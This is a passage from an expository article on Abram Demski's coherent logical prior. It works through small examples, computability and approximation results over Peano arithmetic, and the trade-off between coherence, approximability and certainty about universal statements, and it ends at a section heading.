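Demski proves the theorem by checking four rules, which he simplified from a 2003 paper by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. A refutable sentence gets probability 0 because the process never keeps it, and a provable sentence gets 1 because nothing can exclude it. If A implies B, every list that contains A also contains B, so P(A) ≤ P(B).

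The fourth rule is P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). A list contains "A or B" exactly when it contains at least one of the two, because a list with both not-A and not-B would contradict it. A list contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the lists with both sentences twice, and the right-hand side counts them once under "or" and once under "and". (The last line of the printed proof has "A or B" in one place where it should have "A and B".)

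### A pool of five sentences

In a small example, the grammar produces only a, not-a, b, not-b and "a implies b", each with probability 1/5. The first sentence drawn always stays on the list. After that, some sentences may contradict the list or already follow from it, and the next sentence drawn that does neither rules out more possibilities.

| First sentence | What decides the rest | Chance of a | Chance of b |
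|---|---|---|---|
| a | b or "a implies b" makes b true, not-b makes it false | 1 | 2/3 |
| not-a | b or not-b | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | a or not-a | 1/2 | 1 |
| not-b | a makes a true, not-a or "a implies b" makes it false | 1/3 | 0 |
| a implies b | any of the other four sentences | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The last row takes one more step. After "a implies b", each of the other four sentences is equally likely to come next. If a comes next, b must be true. If not-a comes next, b is still open and has an even chance of being true. If b comes next, a is still open and also has an even chance. If not-b comes next, a must be false. The chance of a is therefore (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4 = 3/8, and the chance of b is (1 + 1/2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 5/8.

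Averaging over the five first draws gives

P(a) = (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 3/8)/5 = 53/120,

P(b) = (2/3 + 1/2 + 1 + 0 + 5/8)/5 = 67/120.

The sentences a and b would each have probability 1/2 if the pool held only a, not-a, b and not-b. Adding "a implies b" makes b more likely and a less likely. The probability is 37/120 that both are true, 16/120 that only a is, 30/120 that only b is and 37/120 that neither is. "A implies b" is false only when a is true and b is false, so its probability is 104/120. It would be 90/120 if a and b were independent and each had probability 1/2.

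The example also shows that two ways of adding an axiom can give different probabilities. Demski's process starts with an empty list, and one makes an axiom certain by conditioning on it. After conditioning on "a implies b", the probability of a is 37/104, or about 0.356. If the process instead starts with "a implies b" already on the list, the probability of a is 3/8, or 0.375. The results differ because conditioning also counts runs where the implication is true only because a is false, such as those that began with not-a.

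*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*, a later forum post, describes the version that draws programs, with the axioms placed first on the list. Both methods produce coherent probability assignments that give the axioms probability 1.

### Minimum probabilities and the choice of weights

A sentence that does not contradict itself will always go on the list if it comes up first. The chance of that is at least w(S), so

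P(S) ≥ w(S), or about 2 to the minus its length.

A consistent sentence of length 20 therefore has a probability of at least about one in a million. If not-S is also consistent, P(S) is at most 1 − w(not-S). So a sentence that is neither provable nor refutable never has probability 0 or 1. Hutter and colleagues call such a prior strongly Cournot.

This is the minimum that Hahn and the others at the MIRI workshop wanted. It limits how much evidence a hypothesis needs. Suppose a hypothesis S of length 20 implies some observations that together had probability 2⁻¹⁵. After the observations, its probability is P(S)/2⁻¹⁵, which is at least 2⁻²⁰/2⁻¹⁵ = 1/32. A more complicated hypothesis starts lower and may need more evidence to reach the same probability. The guarantee covers only this initial increase, and the probability of a universal claim may level off below 1 however many instances one checks.

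The same reasoning applies to theories with several axioms. Demski defines the probability of a set of sentences as the chance that all of them appear on the list, which equals the probability of their conjunction. If three sentences are consistent together, the process may draw them one after another at the start, so their joint probability is at least the product of their weights, and short theories are therefore more likely than long ones.

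All these values depend on the grammar. In the five-sentence example, if "a implies b" comes up half the time and each of the other four sentences one time in eight, P(a) falls from 53/120 (about 0.44) to 19/48 (about 0.40) and P(b) rises to 29/48, although the logic is unchanged.

The grammar also makes a sentence more likely than its negation. If it begins one sentence in six with "not", it produces not-a only a sixth as often as a. In a pool of just those two sentences, a would have probability 6/7 purely because of the notation. Hahn avoids this by assuming a measure of length under which a sentence and its negation have equal weight. An atomic sentence with no connection to any axiom then gets probability 1/2.

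Demski's prior draws short sentences more often than long ones. In *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, a 2013 forum thread, a participant suggested choosing uniformly from a finite set of sentences instead. He argued that the universal prior's preference for short programs looked like a trick to keep an infinite sum finite, and that a finite set doesn't need this trick. Another participant replied that this "defeats the whole point", because such a prior would no longer favour simple theories and could not serve as a general account of induction. Equal weights are also impossible over an infinite set of sentences.

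### How close is it to the universal prior?

To compare the new prior with priors based on programs, Demski first changed M so that programs could print their bits in any order. He did this because the consequences of a theory do not arrive in numerical order. Each program prints pairs of a location and a bit, such as (40, 1), which sets bit 40 to 1. A program may later print (40, 0), and Demski considered three ways of handling the conflict. The last column shows the result for a program that prints only (40, 1), (7, 0) and (40, 0), in that order.

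| Variant | Rule for conflicting pairs | Bits the example program sets |
|---|---|---|
| M′₁ | The earliest pair for a location counts | Bit 40 is 1, bit 7 is 0 |
| M′₂ | A program that prints conflicting pairs contributes nothing at all | None |
| M′₃ | The latest pair counts, and a location that keeps changing forever gets no value | Bit 40 is 0, bit 7 is 0 |

Each variant can reproduce the one before it. M′₁ can reproduce M because a program may print its locations in order. M′₂ can reproduce M′₁ because one can wrap any program in a checker that suppresses a second pair for the same location. M′₃ can reproduce M′₂ because a program can cancel itself by printing conflicting pairs for every location forever. Each variant is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the prior before it. Demski conjectured that the reverse never holds, so that each variant is strictly more powerful than the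 last. He set M′₃ aside as possibly too powerful to be useful, citing work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on a related distribution that no program can approximate.

M′₂ most closely matches the logical prior, because a program that contradicts itself loses everything it has printed, much as an inconsistent set of axioms "self-destructs" in Demski's 2009 message. Demski considered using one of these variants to generate the sentences in his own process, but thought it unnecessarily complicated. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* later took up the related idea of sampling programs.

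To compare the logical prior with M′₂, Demski had to make it predict bits. He uses a constant for the whole sequence and two functions, one that puts a 0 at the front of a sequence and one that puts a 1 there. "The sequence begins 0011" then becomes an equation, and he takes its probability under P as the probability of the string 0011. The notation alone allows one sequence to begin with both 0 and 1, so a full treatment would need axioms to exclude that.

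The comparison uses a looser standard than the one M meets. P₁ exponentially dominates P₂ if there are positive constants α and β such that P₁(x) > αP₂(x)^β for every x. If P₂(x) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and α is 1/8, multiplicative dominance guarantees that P₁(x) is above 2⁻¹⁰³, but exponential dominance with β = 2 guarantees only that it is above 2⁻²⁰³. P₁ may therefore need a fixed multiple of the evidence P₂ needs. Two priors are exponentially equivalent if each exponentially dominates the other.

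Demski conjectured that the logical prior and M′₂ are exponentially equivalent, and sketched an argument in each direction without proving either.

To show that M′₂ dominates the logical prior, he describes a machine that reads random bits as sentences and prints every (location, bit) pair that follows from them. M′₂ runs all machines, so it runs this one with some fixed probability. If a theory is inconsistent, the machine eventually prints conflicting pairs, and M′₂ drops that theory. But an endless stream of random sentences will almost certainly include a contradiction, and M′₂ would then drop the whole stream. Demski's process discards only the sentence that causes the contradiction and continues. The machine would have to stop reading after finitely many sentences or imitate the rejections in some other way, and his sketch does not cover this.

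In the other direction, Demski relies on the fact that first-order logic can describe any computation, so every program that contributes to M′₂ has a counterpart among the theories. The counterpart may be longer, but he expects its length to grow only in proportion to the program's. If a 100-bit program needed a 500-bit theory, for example, its weight would drop from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, a kind of loss that exponential dominance allows.

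Even a full proof would give a weaker guarantee than M has. A fair coin gives every sequence of n flips probability 2⁻ⁿ. With β = 2, the logical prior would be guaranteed to give such a sequence only α × 2⁻²ⁿ, so its shortfall could grow by one bit with every flip. A participant in the 2013 thread was more optimistic, writing without proof that one can show the two kinds of prior to be "not too different", so the logical one cannot do too badly where algorithmic induction does well.

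### The limits Demski named

Computer programs such as AM and Graffiti had produced mathematical conjectures with some success, but Demski found it hard to analyse what the programs did in terms of probability. He hoped that his prior would help, but did not claim that it solved the problem of logical omniscience. He also acknowledged that the probability of a universal claim does not approach 1 as its instances accumulate. He wrote that this agrees with the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in some cases.

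Demski hoped that the approximations to P would work for a reasoner with limited time. If an approximation cannot find a proof of a sentence in the time allowed, it treats the sentence like an unprovable one, whose probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. Suppose "for all x, S(x)" follows from what the reasoner knows, but only by a very long proof. Demski expected its probability to rise as more instances S(1), S(2) and so on turned out to be true. He said he could not make this expectation precise without further assumptions about how the approximation works. He also thought it was unclear how to study this behavior with the universal prior, because it is hard to pick out a single belief from a program.

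## Can a coherent prior be computed, or only approached?

No program can compute a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic, but Demski's paper contains a short program that approaches one by random sampling. No one can tell from the program's output how close it is to a coherent one.

### Why no program can compute one

No program can compute a coherent assignment over PA. Such a program could also compute a completion of PA, meaning a consistent extension that decides every sentence. The completion would then be a computable set of axioms, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

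Now suppose that P is coherent over PA and computable. A program can then walk through all the sentences of the language in order, giving each one an answer, true or false. It joins its answers so far with "and" into one long sentence ψ. At the start ψ is "0 = 0", with probability 1. At each new sentence φ, the program does the following:

1. Form the two candidates "ψ and φ" and "ψ and not-φ". Their probabilities add up to P(ψ), which is above 0, so at least one of them is above 0.
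2. Calculate both probabilities to within 1/10, then 1/100, then 1/1000, and so on.
3. Stop as soon as one calculated value is larger than its margin of error. The true probability of that candidate must be above 0.
4. Make that candidate the new ψ and move on to the next sentence.

Suppose the candidates have probabilities 0.0003 and 0. The second never passes the test in step 3. The first passes by the time the margin is 0.0001, because the calculated value is then at least 0.0002. No finite calculation can show that a probability is exactly 0, but the walk only requires finding one candidate with a positive probability, and there always is one.

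The answers collected so far always have positive joint probability, so PA cannot refute them. The full set of answers includes every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. If P were computable, the walk would therefore produce a computable completion of PA. No such completion exists, so P cannot be computable.

Mercier and colleagues prove their Theorem 6 in this way. The conclusion is older, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) states it in one sentence. The walk avoids a gap in a shorter argument. The shorter argument is that no program can compute P because P gives every theorem probability 1 and no program can decide which sentences are theorems. But P may also give probability 1 to sentences that PA does not prove, so a value of 1 does not identify a theorem.

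Lower bounds that rise towards the true values cannot be computed either. Since P(φ) + P(not-φ) = 1, a lower bound on P(not-φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ). If such lower bounds were computable, the upper and lower bounds would converge on P(φ), and P would be computable after all.

The proof depends on arithmetic. With an empty base theory, a computable coherent assignment exists. It can give probability 1 to there being exactly one object and to every predicate being false, and a program can then check any sentence directly. Demski's prior also starts from an empty list, so the proof needs one more step to cover it. The prior gives a positive probability to every consistent sentence, including the conjunction of the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory to which Gödel's theorem already applies. If Demski's P were computable, conditioning it on that conjunction would give a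 computable assignment that is coherent over Robinson arithmetic, which the same walk rules out.

### The simplest assignment a program can approach

Mercier and colleagues also show that some coherent assignments over PA are approximable. They go through the sentences in a fixed order and add each one to PA unless it contradicts what is already there, in which case they add its negation. This is Demski's process without the randomness. At stage t, a program can imitate it by searching t steps for each contradiction. The program's answer to the first sentence changes at most once, if the search finds a contradiction. Once that answer is final, the second settles, then the third, and so on.

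A prior that gives probability 1 to every sentence in the resulting completion and 0 to the rest is coherent, but it cannot learn. Conditioning on a sentence with probability 1 changes nothing, and conditioning on one with probability 0 is undefined. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several completions from different starting observations, for example one in which a coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails, and take a weighted average. Conditioning on an observation can then remove some completions and raise the weight of the others. Unlike Demski's prior, an average of finitely many completions still gives probability 0 to many sentences that PA cannot refute.

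### Demski's program, line by line

Demski's program estimates P(A) for one sentence A. It uses three numbers, which all start at 1. The first, t, is the time allowed for each contradiction search. The other two, y and n, count the samples that ended with A and with not-A. Each pass through the program works as follows:

1. Empty the list of sentences.
2. Draw a random sentence from the grammar and add it to the end of the list.
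3. Search for a contradiction in the list for time t.
4. If the search finds one, take the newest sentence off again. Demski calls this backtracking.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list contains A or not-A.
6. If it contains A, add 1 to y. Otherwise add 1 to n.
7. Add 1 to t and begin the next pass.

The estimate is y/(n + y). Both y and n start at 1, so the estimate starts at 1/2, and if three of the first four samples end with A, it becomes 4/6. Any method of searching for contradictions works if it would eventually find every contradiction that exists.

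The printed code contains a mistake. It stores the latest sentence in a variable s and ends the inner loop when s is A or not-A, but it never clears s. If the program draws A and then removes it because of a contradiction, s is still A, so the loop ends and the program counts A as accepted. The next pass begins with the old s, so it skips the drawing and repeats the first result. As printed, the code would push every estimate towards 0 or 1. Demski's description in words correctly ends the loop when the *theory* includes A or not-A. Clearing s after each removal and at the start of each pass fixes the code.

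The pool of five equally likely sentences (a, not-a, b, not-b and "a implies b") shows how the time limit matters. The only contradiction that takes any reasoning to find is between a, "a implies b" and not-b. Suppose the search needs more than 1,000 steps to find it. During the first 1,000 passes, whichever of a and not-a comes up first stays on the list, so a has a one-half chance of being in each sample. After that, the program rejects a whenever it contradicts sentences already on the list, and the chance falls to the true value, 53/120 or about 0.442. The early samples remain in the count, so after 10,000 passes the expected ratio is about 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.442, or 0.448. It gets closer to 0.442 with every further pass.

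### Does the ratio really converge?

Demski proves in Theorem 2 that y/(n + y) approaches P(A) as t grows. Every contradiction can be found in finite time, so samples with an undetected contradiction become rare. Consistent samples do not become rare, so they eventually make up nearly all of the counts, and they contain A with probability P(A).

There are infinitely many possible contradictions, so no time limit is long enough to find them all, but only finitely many matter for getting within 0.01 of P(A). The ideal process, which rejects every contradiction, always settles A after finitely many draws. Some finite collection of draw sequences that settle A therefore has a total probability of at least 0.99. These sequences involve only finitely many contradictions, so some time limit T is enough to find them all. From pass T onwards, the program treats these sequences exactly as the ideal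 process would, and its chance of ending with A is within 0.01 of P(A). A smaller margin needs a larger T. Since every pass uses fresh random draws, the ratio then converges to P(A) with probability 1 by the law of large numbers.

A second difficulty is that a pass may never end. Suppose the list contains "A implies B", "A implies not-B", "not-A implies B" and "not-A implies not-B". These four sentences are inconsistent, but a short search may miss this. The contradiction is easier to find once A or not-A is added. Depending on how the search works, the program could therefore reject both A and not-A every time they came up. The four sentences would stay on the list, because backtracking removes only the newest sentence. The program can be repaired by abandoning any pass that has not settled A after t draws. Such passes become rare as t grows, so the theorem holds for the repaired program.

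P(A) can also be approximated without random sampling. At stage t, a program can take every sequence of up to t draws from the first t sentences, apply the same rules with time limit t, and add up the probabilities of the sequences that end with A. These sums converge to P(A) by the same argument, so P is approximable in the strict sense.

### No program can bound the error

For every sentence and margin of error, some time limit T is long enough, but no program can calculate T in every case. If one could, we could find P(A) to within 0.001, or any other margin, by calculating T and running the approximation for that long. P would then be computable, which the walk rules out. The same argument applies to every program that converges to a coherent assignment over PA.

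In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild explains what is missing by comparison with computing pi. Once a program has printed 3.1415, we know that pi lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and each further digit makes the interval ten times smaller. This works because the program never takes back a digit. Lopez-Wild points out that if it could rewrite its output, no finite part of the output would be enough to establish anything certain about the final value. Demski's program can revise its estimates in this way.

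The revisions can also go in either direction, so an early estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound. In the five-sentence pool, finding the one hard contradiction lowers the chance of a from 1/2 to 53/120 and raises the chance of b from 1/2 to 67/120.

### A refutation a million steps long

Suppose PA is first on the list and refutes A, but the search needs a million steps to find the refutation. The true value of P(A) is 0. If A and not-A come out equally often before the refutation is found, the program's estimate stays close to 1/2 for the first million passes. During that time, its output looks just like the output for an undecidable sentence with probability 1/2.

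Once the search finds the refutation, every later sample adds to n. But y is already about 500,000, so the ratio falls below 0.01 only after 50 million passes. Since each pass includes at least one full search of length t, the first million passes take at least 5 × 10¹¹ search steps, and 50 million take at least 1.25 × 10¹⁵, or 2,500 times as many. Discarding old samples would shorten the wait after the refutation is found, but not the time needed to find it. If the shortest refutation is too long for any computer to find, the estimate will stay near 1/2 however long the program runs.

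Convergence allows much worse behaviour. Any program that converges to P can be changed to give A the value 0.99 for its first 10^100 stages and then carry on as before, and its limit will be the same. Garrabrant and colleagues object to coherence in the limit because an approximation may give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it proves the theorem. They add that requiring probability 1 at stage n for every theorem with a proof of length n or less would not help, since the values at earlier stages would still be arbitrary.

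Demski's own program is not arbitrary, and its provisional answers are sometimes sensible. For example, the pool might contain the ten sentences "the 10^100th digit of pi is 0" to "the 10^100th digit of pi is 9" and their negations, all equally likely to be drawn. A short proof shows that the digit has exactly one value. Once the search is long enough to use this fact, the ten digits are interchangeable, so each has a probability of 1/10, long before anyone could calculate the digit. In the full language the symmetry fails, because a grammar that writes 9 as "the number after the number after …" makes sentences about 9 longer and rarer than sentences about 0. Theorem 2 covers neither case, because it concerns only the limit.

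Mercier and colleagues are harsher, arguing that for finite reasoners, a probability known only in the limit is as useless as one that arithmetic cannot define at all. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they know how quickly the error shrinks as the sample grows, and no such rate is available here. The conditional probabilities P(A | B) are ratios of approximable numbers, so a program can approach them too, but again without an error bound. Later researchers tried to do better by placing requirements on the approximations themselves, such as uniform coherence.

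### The two 2012 proposals compared

No algorithm can compute the prior of Hutter and colleagues, even in the limit. *Logical Induction* (2016) credits the proof to a 2013 paper by Sawin and Demski. The prior satisfies the Gaifman condition, which in first-order PA forces true sentences to have probability 1 and false ones 0. If the prior were computable in the limit, a formula of arithmetic could define it, and therefore also the set of true sentences, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible.

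| | Hutter and colleagues | Demski |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent? | Yes, and also Gaifman and Cournot | Yes, with a positive probability for every consistent sentence |
| Approximable? | No | Yes, by sampling random theories |
| Speed | No program converges to it | Converges, with no computable bound on the error |

### Recent work on computable credences

Mercier and colleagues' 2026 paper is part of a wider programme that studies what reasoners limited to computation can believe. Lopez-Wild, one of the paper's three authors, calls the programme computable Bayesian epistemology. It keeps the ordinary theory of rational belief but requires that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, be able to do everything the reasoner does. It ignores limits on time and memory, so its results apply to any real reasoner no more powerful than a Turing machine.

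Lopez-Wild's main theorem concerns beliefs that are finitely but not countably additive. Bruno de Finetti held that a person could reasonably have such beliefs about a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, in which each ticket has probability 0 but some ticket is certain to win. Lopez-Wild proves that no program can compute such beliefs on the spaces probabilists normally use. The theorem excludes none of the coherent assignments over PA, because compactness makes them all countably additive over models, and the difficulty with PA comes from arithmetic instead.

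Lopez-Wild also argues that if no computable reasoner can meet a standard, real reasoners have no obligation to meet it. Given the impossibility proof, this means nobody is obliged to have coherent beliefs about all of arithmetic. Lopez-Wild contrasts this view with that of the philosopher Jennifer Carr, who defends the study of ideal reasoners while accepting that people cannot meet the standards such reasoners set. On her view, coherence could still be the right ideal despite the impossibility proof, and a coherent prior could serve as a standard for judging beliefs. Lopez-Wild's view requires a weaker standard that a program can satisfy.

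Mercier and colleagues looked for a weaker requirement and did not settle on one. A computable assignment that ignores all logical relations between sentences is easy to write down, but then there is little reason to use a logical language. One intermediate option is to allow "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. Another is to require only that P(B | A and "A implies B") = 1, so that a reasoner who has learned A and that A implies B concludes B, without having to know every theorem in advance. Demski describes a related proposal that Gaifman made in 2004, which assigns probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and requires consistency only along chains of deduction that stay inside the set.

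## Can checking instances make a universal statement certain?

Suppose a reasoner checks the instances of a true universal statement about the numbers one after another. Hutter and colleagues designed their prior so that the statement's probability would rise to 1. Under Demski's prior, that probability can level off well below 1. In 2013, Demski and the mathematician Will Sawin studied a compromise between the two priors and found that it has a serious drawback of its own.

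### A statement whose every instance is provable

The consistency of PA amounts to the statement "for all n, n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". To check the instance for n = 1,000, one decodes 1,000 into a list of sentences, tests whether each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, and sees whether the last is 0 = 1. This calculation is finite, and PA can reproduce it step by step. If PA is consistent, no number passes the test, so PA proves the instance for every ordinary number. Any coherent assignment over PA therefore gives probability 1 to each instance and each finite conjunction of instances.

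However, PA does not prove the universal statement, so a run of Demski's process that starts with PA may still draw the negation and keep it. The probability of PA's consistency is therefore at most 1 minus the length weight of the negation, as with any undecided sentence. If that weight is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the limit is too close to 1 to matter. But the process also accepts many other sentences that imply the negation, so the actual probability may be much lower, and nothing in the construction pushes it towards 1.

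Checking instances does not help, because they already have probability 1 and conditioning on them changes nothing.

A reasoner could add the consistency of PA as a new axiom. But the stronger theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the reasoner would have the same doubt about that theory.

The doubt also spreads to properties that have nothing to do with proofs. Let B be a property that the axioms leave open, such as "toss number n came up heads", and compare two hypotheses:

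- H: B holds of every number.
- K: B holds of exactly those numbers that do not encode a proof of 0 = 1, and some number does encode one.

K does not contradict PA, because the axioms allow a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 and put no restriction on B. PA proves that 0 does not encode such a proof, so PA and K together imply B(0), and likewise B(1), B(2) and every other instance. H and K therefore agree on every observation anyone could make, even though PA and K together also imply that B fails for some number.

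Suppose H has probability 0.06 and K has 0.02. Both imply the first n instances, so the probability of those instances never falls below 0.08, however large n is. The probability of H given the instances is 0.06 divided by the probability of the instances, so it never rises above 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. Demski's prior gives K a positive probability because K is consistent with PA. Any other coherent prior over PA that gives a positive probability to every sentence PA cannot refute has a similar limit.

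Whether this is a fault depends on what one takes the sentences to be about. K is true in the models of PA in which a nonstandard number encodes the "proof". Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom would exclude these models, but no set of first-order axioms true of the ordinary numbers excludes every nonstandard model. However, PA is consistent exactly when a program that searches for a contradiction in PA runs forever. Someone who asks whether that program will ever stop means after an ordinary number of steps, so for them stopping at a nonstandard step is not a possibility.

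### What the Gaifman condition costs in arithmetic

The Gaifman condition rules out nonstandard exceptions. Every finite conjunction of instances of PA's consistency statement has probability 1, so the condition gives the universal statement probability 1 too.

There are good reasons to want checked instances to make a universal statement certain. Mercier and colleagues point out that if the things we talk about form a sequence, then "all swans are white" just means that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. An empiricist may hold that no uncertainty should remain once every observation in the sequence has been made. A more practical person may accept that there are objects outside the sequence but see no use in reasoning about them, since nobody will ever come across them.

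In arithmetic the condition does far more than settle the consistency of PA. By Theorem 3 of the same paper, a coherent assignment over PA that satisfies it gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. (The printed theorem has a product where the rule for mutually exclusive sentences needs a sum.) The proof starts from the simplest sentences and adds one layer of quantifiers at a time:

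1. Take "there is an n with R(n)", where a program can check R. If it is true, a calculation finds such an n and PA proves the sentence, so it has probability 1. If it is false, PA refutes R(0), R(1) and so on. Every finite disjunction of them has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does the whole sentence.
2. A Pi-1 sentence is the negation of a sentence of that form. Its probability is 1 minus the other's, so it also gets 1 if true and 0 if false.
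3. Take "there is an n such that for all m, R(n, m)". Each instance is a Pi-1 sentence, whose probability is already fixed. If one instance is true, the disjunctions that include it have probability 1. If none is, every finite disjunction has probability 0. The Gaifman condition passes the value on to the whole sentence.
4. Negation now settles the Pi-2 sentences, and the same two moves settle sentences with three layers of quantifiers, four layers, and so on.

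For example, if there are infinitely many twin primes, PA proves "there is a pair above n" for each n by exhibiting a pair, so the twin prime conjecture gets probability 1. If there is a last pair, then for any n beyond it PA refutes every candidate pair above n, so "there is a pair above n" gets probability 0, and so does the conjecture. Computing the conjecture's probability to within 0.1 would therefore settle it.

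No program can even converge to such an assignment. Suppose one did. Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers allows a sentence to mention its own code, so we can build a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "there is no stage after which the program's guesses for D all stay above 1/2". If D is true, its probability is 1 and the guesses converge to 1, so they stay above 1/2 from some stage on, which makes D false. If D is false, the guesses converge to 0 and do not stay above 1/2, which makes D true. Both cases are contradictory, so no such program exists.

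Tarski's theorem on truth extends this from programs to every formula of arithmetic, however many quantifiers it has. Mercier and colleagues conclude in their Corollary 1 that no such assignment is arithmetically definable. Adding symbols such as B to the language does not change this. The condition that makes universal statements learnable thus also removes all uncertainty about arithmetic, and no method can approximate the resulting probabilities.

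Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and avoided it with a narrower definition. They call a probability recursive if a program can compute its values on the elementary sentences, which combine atomic empirical statements with "and", "or" and "not", as in "toss 13 was heads and toss 20 was not". The definition covers only these sentences because their values determine all the others. A fair coin qualifies, because any combination of n given results has probability 2⁻ⁿ. But the program that computes 2⁻ⁿ doesn't help compute the probability of a sentence that also involves the twin prime conjecture.

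Mercier and colleagues object that a definition of this kind defeats the purpose of including arithmetic in the language, which was to assign probabilities to richer hypotheses. They also consider extending the definition to arithmetical sentences with a limited number of quantifier layers, which is possible because a formula can define truth for sentences with at most, say, five layers, though not for all sentences at once. But a program could then handle only sentences whose quantifiers have explicit bounds, such as "for all x below 1,000", and the authors reject the idea as far too restrictive.

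### Certainty for Pi-1 sentences only

A more modest goal is to become certain of the true Pi-1 sentences and leave the rest open. Raising the probability of a Pi-1 sentence while its instances keep passing seems safe, since a program will eventually find any counterexample and can then drop the probability to 0.

In July 2013, after a MIRI workshop that month, Sawin, then at Princeton, and Demski, then at the University of Southern California, wrote a report on a drawback of priors that converge to 1 on true Pi-1 sentences. MIRI released it in December 2014. According to the abstract, a prior that converges this way and has "some plausible coherence properties" must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Pi-2 sentences.

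Very little coherence is enough for a result of this kind. Let a program assign each sentence φ a number Pₜ(φ) at stage t, and assume that:

1. if φ is a true Pi-1 sentence, Pₜ(φ) converges to 1;
2. if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and Pₜ(φ) converges to 1, then Pₜ(ψ) converges to 0.

Now use Gödel's method to build a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to

"for all n there is an m > n with Pₘ(S) < 1/100".

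In words, the program's value for S falls below 1/100 infinitely often. This is a Pi-2 sentence because a program can check whether Pₘ(S) is below 1/100 for any given m.

Suppose S is false. Then after some stage, say 5,000, the value never falls below 1/100. "For all m > 5,000, Pₘ(S) ≥ 1/100" is then a true Pi-1 sentence, so its probability converges to 1 by assumption 1. PA proves that this sentence and S are not both true, so the value for S converges to 0 by assumption 2. The value must therefore fall below 1/100 after stage 5,000, which is a contradiction.

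So S is true, and its value falls below 1/100 infinitely often. If the value converges, its limit is at most 1/100. The argument does not depend on that particular figure. Replacing 1/100 with one in a billion lengthens S by only a few digits, because most of S describes the program.

A small change to the argument lowers the limit to 0. The threshold now shrinks with n, and S′ is a sentence equivalent to "for all n above 0 there is an m > n with Pₘ(S′) < 1/n". If S′ were false, then for some n above 0 its value would stay at or above 1/n after stage n. The sentence stating this would be a true Pi-1 sentence, and the two assumptions would again drive the value for S′ to 0, a contradiction. So S′ is true, and if its value converges, the limit is 0. Conditioning on later evidence could not then raise the probability of S′ above 0.

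Both assumptions hold for a crude rule that gives 1 to every Pi-1 sentence without a known counterexample and 0 to every other sentence. This rule gives 0 to both S and its negation, so it is far from coherent. The argument also doesn't show that every such program undervalues a famous Pi-2 sentence like the twin prime conjecture, since S and S′ are about the program's own output.

Demski's prior avoids the result because it does not satisfy assumption 1. Suppose its estimates for S settle at 0.3. Then S is false, and for some stage n the sentence "after stage n, the estimates never fall below 1/100" is true. PA proves that this Pi-1 sentence and S cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the Pi-1 sentence gets at most 0.7. Demski's prior can give S a positive probability because it gives some true Pi-1 sentences a probability below 1.

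### Did the 1982 paper already contain the theorem?

Forum participants asked whether Sawin's result was a special case of Theorem 3.7 in Gaifman and Snir's paper, and those who had looked at it thought it probably was not. The main reason for doubt is that the two works concern different kinds of assignment. Gaifman and Snir's probabilities give 1 to every true sentence of pure arithmetic, so none of them can give a low value to a true Pi-2 sentence, and no program converges to any of them on all sentences. Sawin and Demski's theorem is about values that a program produces in stages.

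Gaifman and Snir (1982) describe a loosely similar trade-off, in which less dogmatic probabilities are harder to define. But they measure that difficulty only on elementary sentences about things like coin tosses.

### Full coherence rules out the compromise

The two assumptions do not require the program's values to converge for every sentence, or the limits to be coherent. No program that also meets both of these conditions can become certain of all the true Pi-1 sentences. A variant of S shows why, using a trick that the logician J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's theorem.

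Suppose such a program exists. We build a sentence T that refers to the values the program assigns to it. Call a stage n *low* if every value for T after stage n is below 2/3, and *high* if every value after stage n is above 1/3. Both are Pi-1 conditions. We choose T so that PA proves it equivalent to "some stage n is low, and no stage up to and including n is high".

The values for T converge. If the limit is below 2/3, some stage is low, and otherwise some stage is high. We then take the earliest stage that is low or high.

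- If it is low and not high, then "this stage is low" is a true Pi-1 sentence and has probability 1. PA can prove that neither this stage nor any before it is high, by pointing for each one to a later value of 1/3 or less. T follows, so T has probability 1. But every value for T after this stage is below 2/3.
- If it is high, then "this stage is high" has probability 1, and it prevents every later stage from making T true. PA can prove that no earlier stage is low, by pointing for each one to a later value of 2/3 or more. So not-T follows, and T has probability 0. But every value for T after this stage is above 1/3.

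Both cases contradict the convergence of the values, so no approximable coherent assignment over PA gives probability 1 to every true Pi-1 sentence. This is stronger than the result about the Gaifman condition, which requires certainty about all true sentences.

### Which property to give up

A prior that is coherent and lets universal statements become certain cannot be approximated by a program. The Gaifman condition has this consequence in arithmetic, and it suits work that aims to define ideal reasoning without carrying it out. A program that becomes certain of the true Pi-1 sentences must be incoherent in the limit or fail to converge on some sentences. Even then, the two weak assumptions are enough to send the probabilities of some true Pi-2 sentences towards 0.

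Demski kept the program and the coherence but gave up certainty. This loss is smaller than the ceiling of 0.75 suggests. In the example with H and K, the probability that the first n numbers all have B falls as n grows, but never below 0.08. It must therefore level off, so each further instance eventually lowers it by almost nothing, and the probability that the next number has B, given that all the earlier ones do, tends to 1.

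Given more and more true instances, the probability that B(0), B(1), B(2) and all the others appear on the list also tends to 1. Almost all the probability therefore ends up on theories in which every ordinary number has B. The quarter that H never gets belongs to theories in which B fails only at a nonstandard number, and no check of an ordinary number can count against those theories.

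## Why does Demski's prior misjudge simple statistical patterns?

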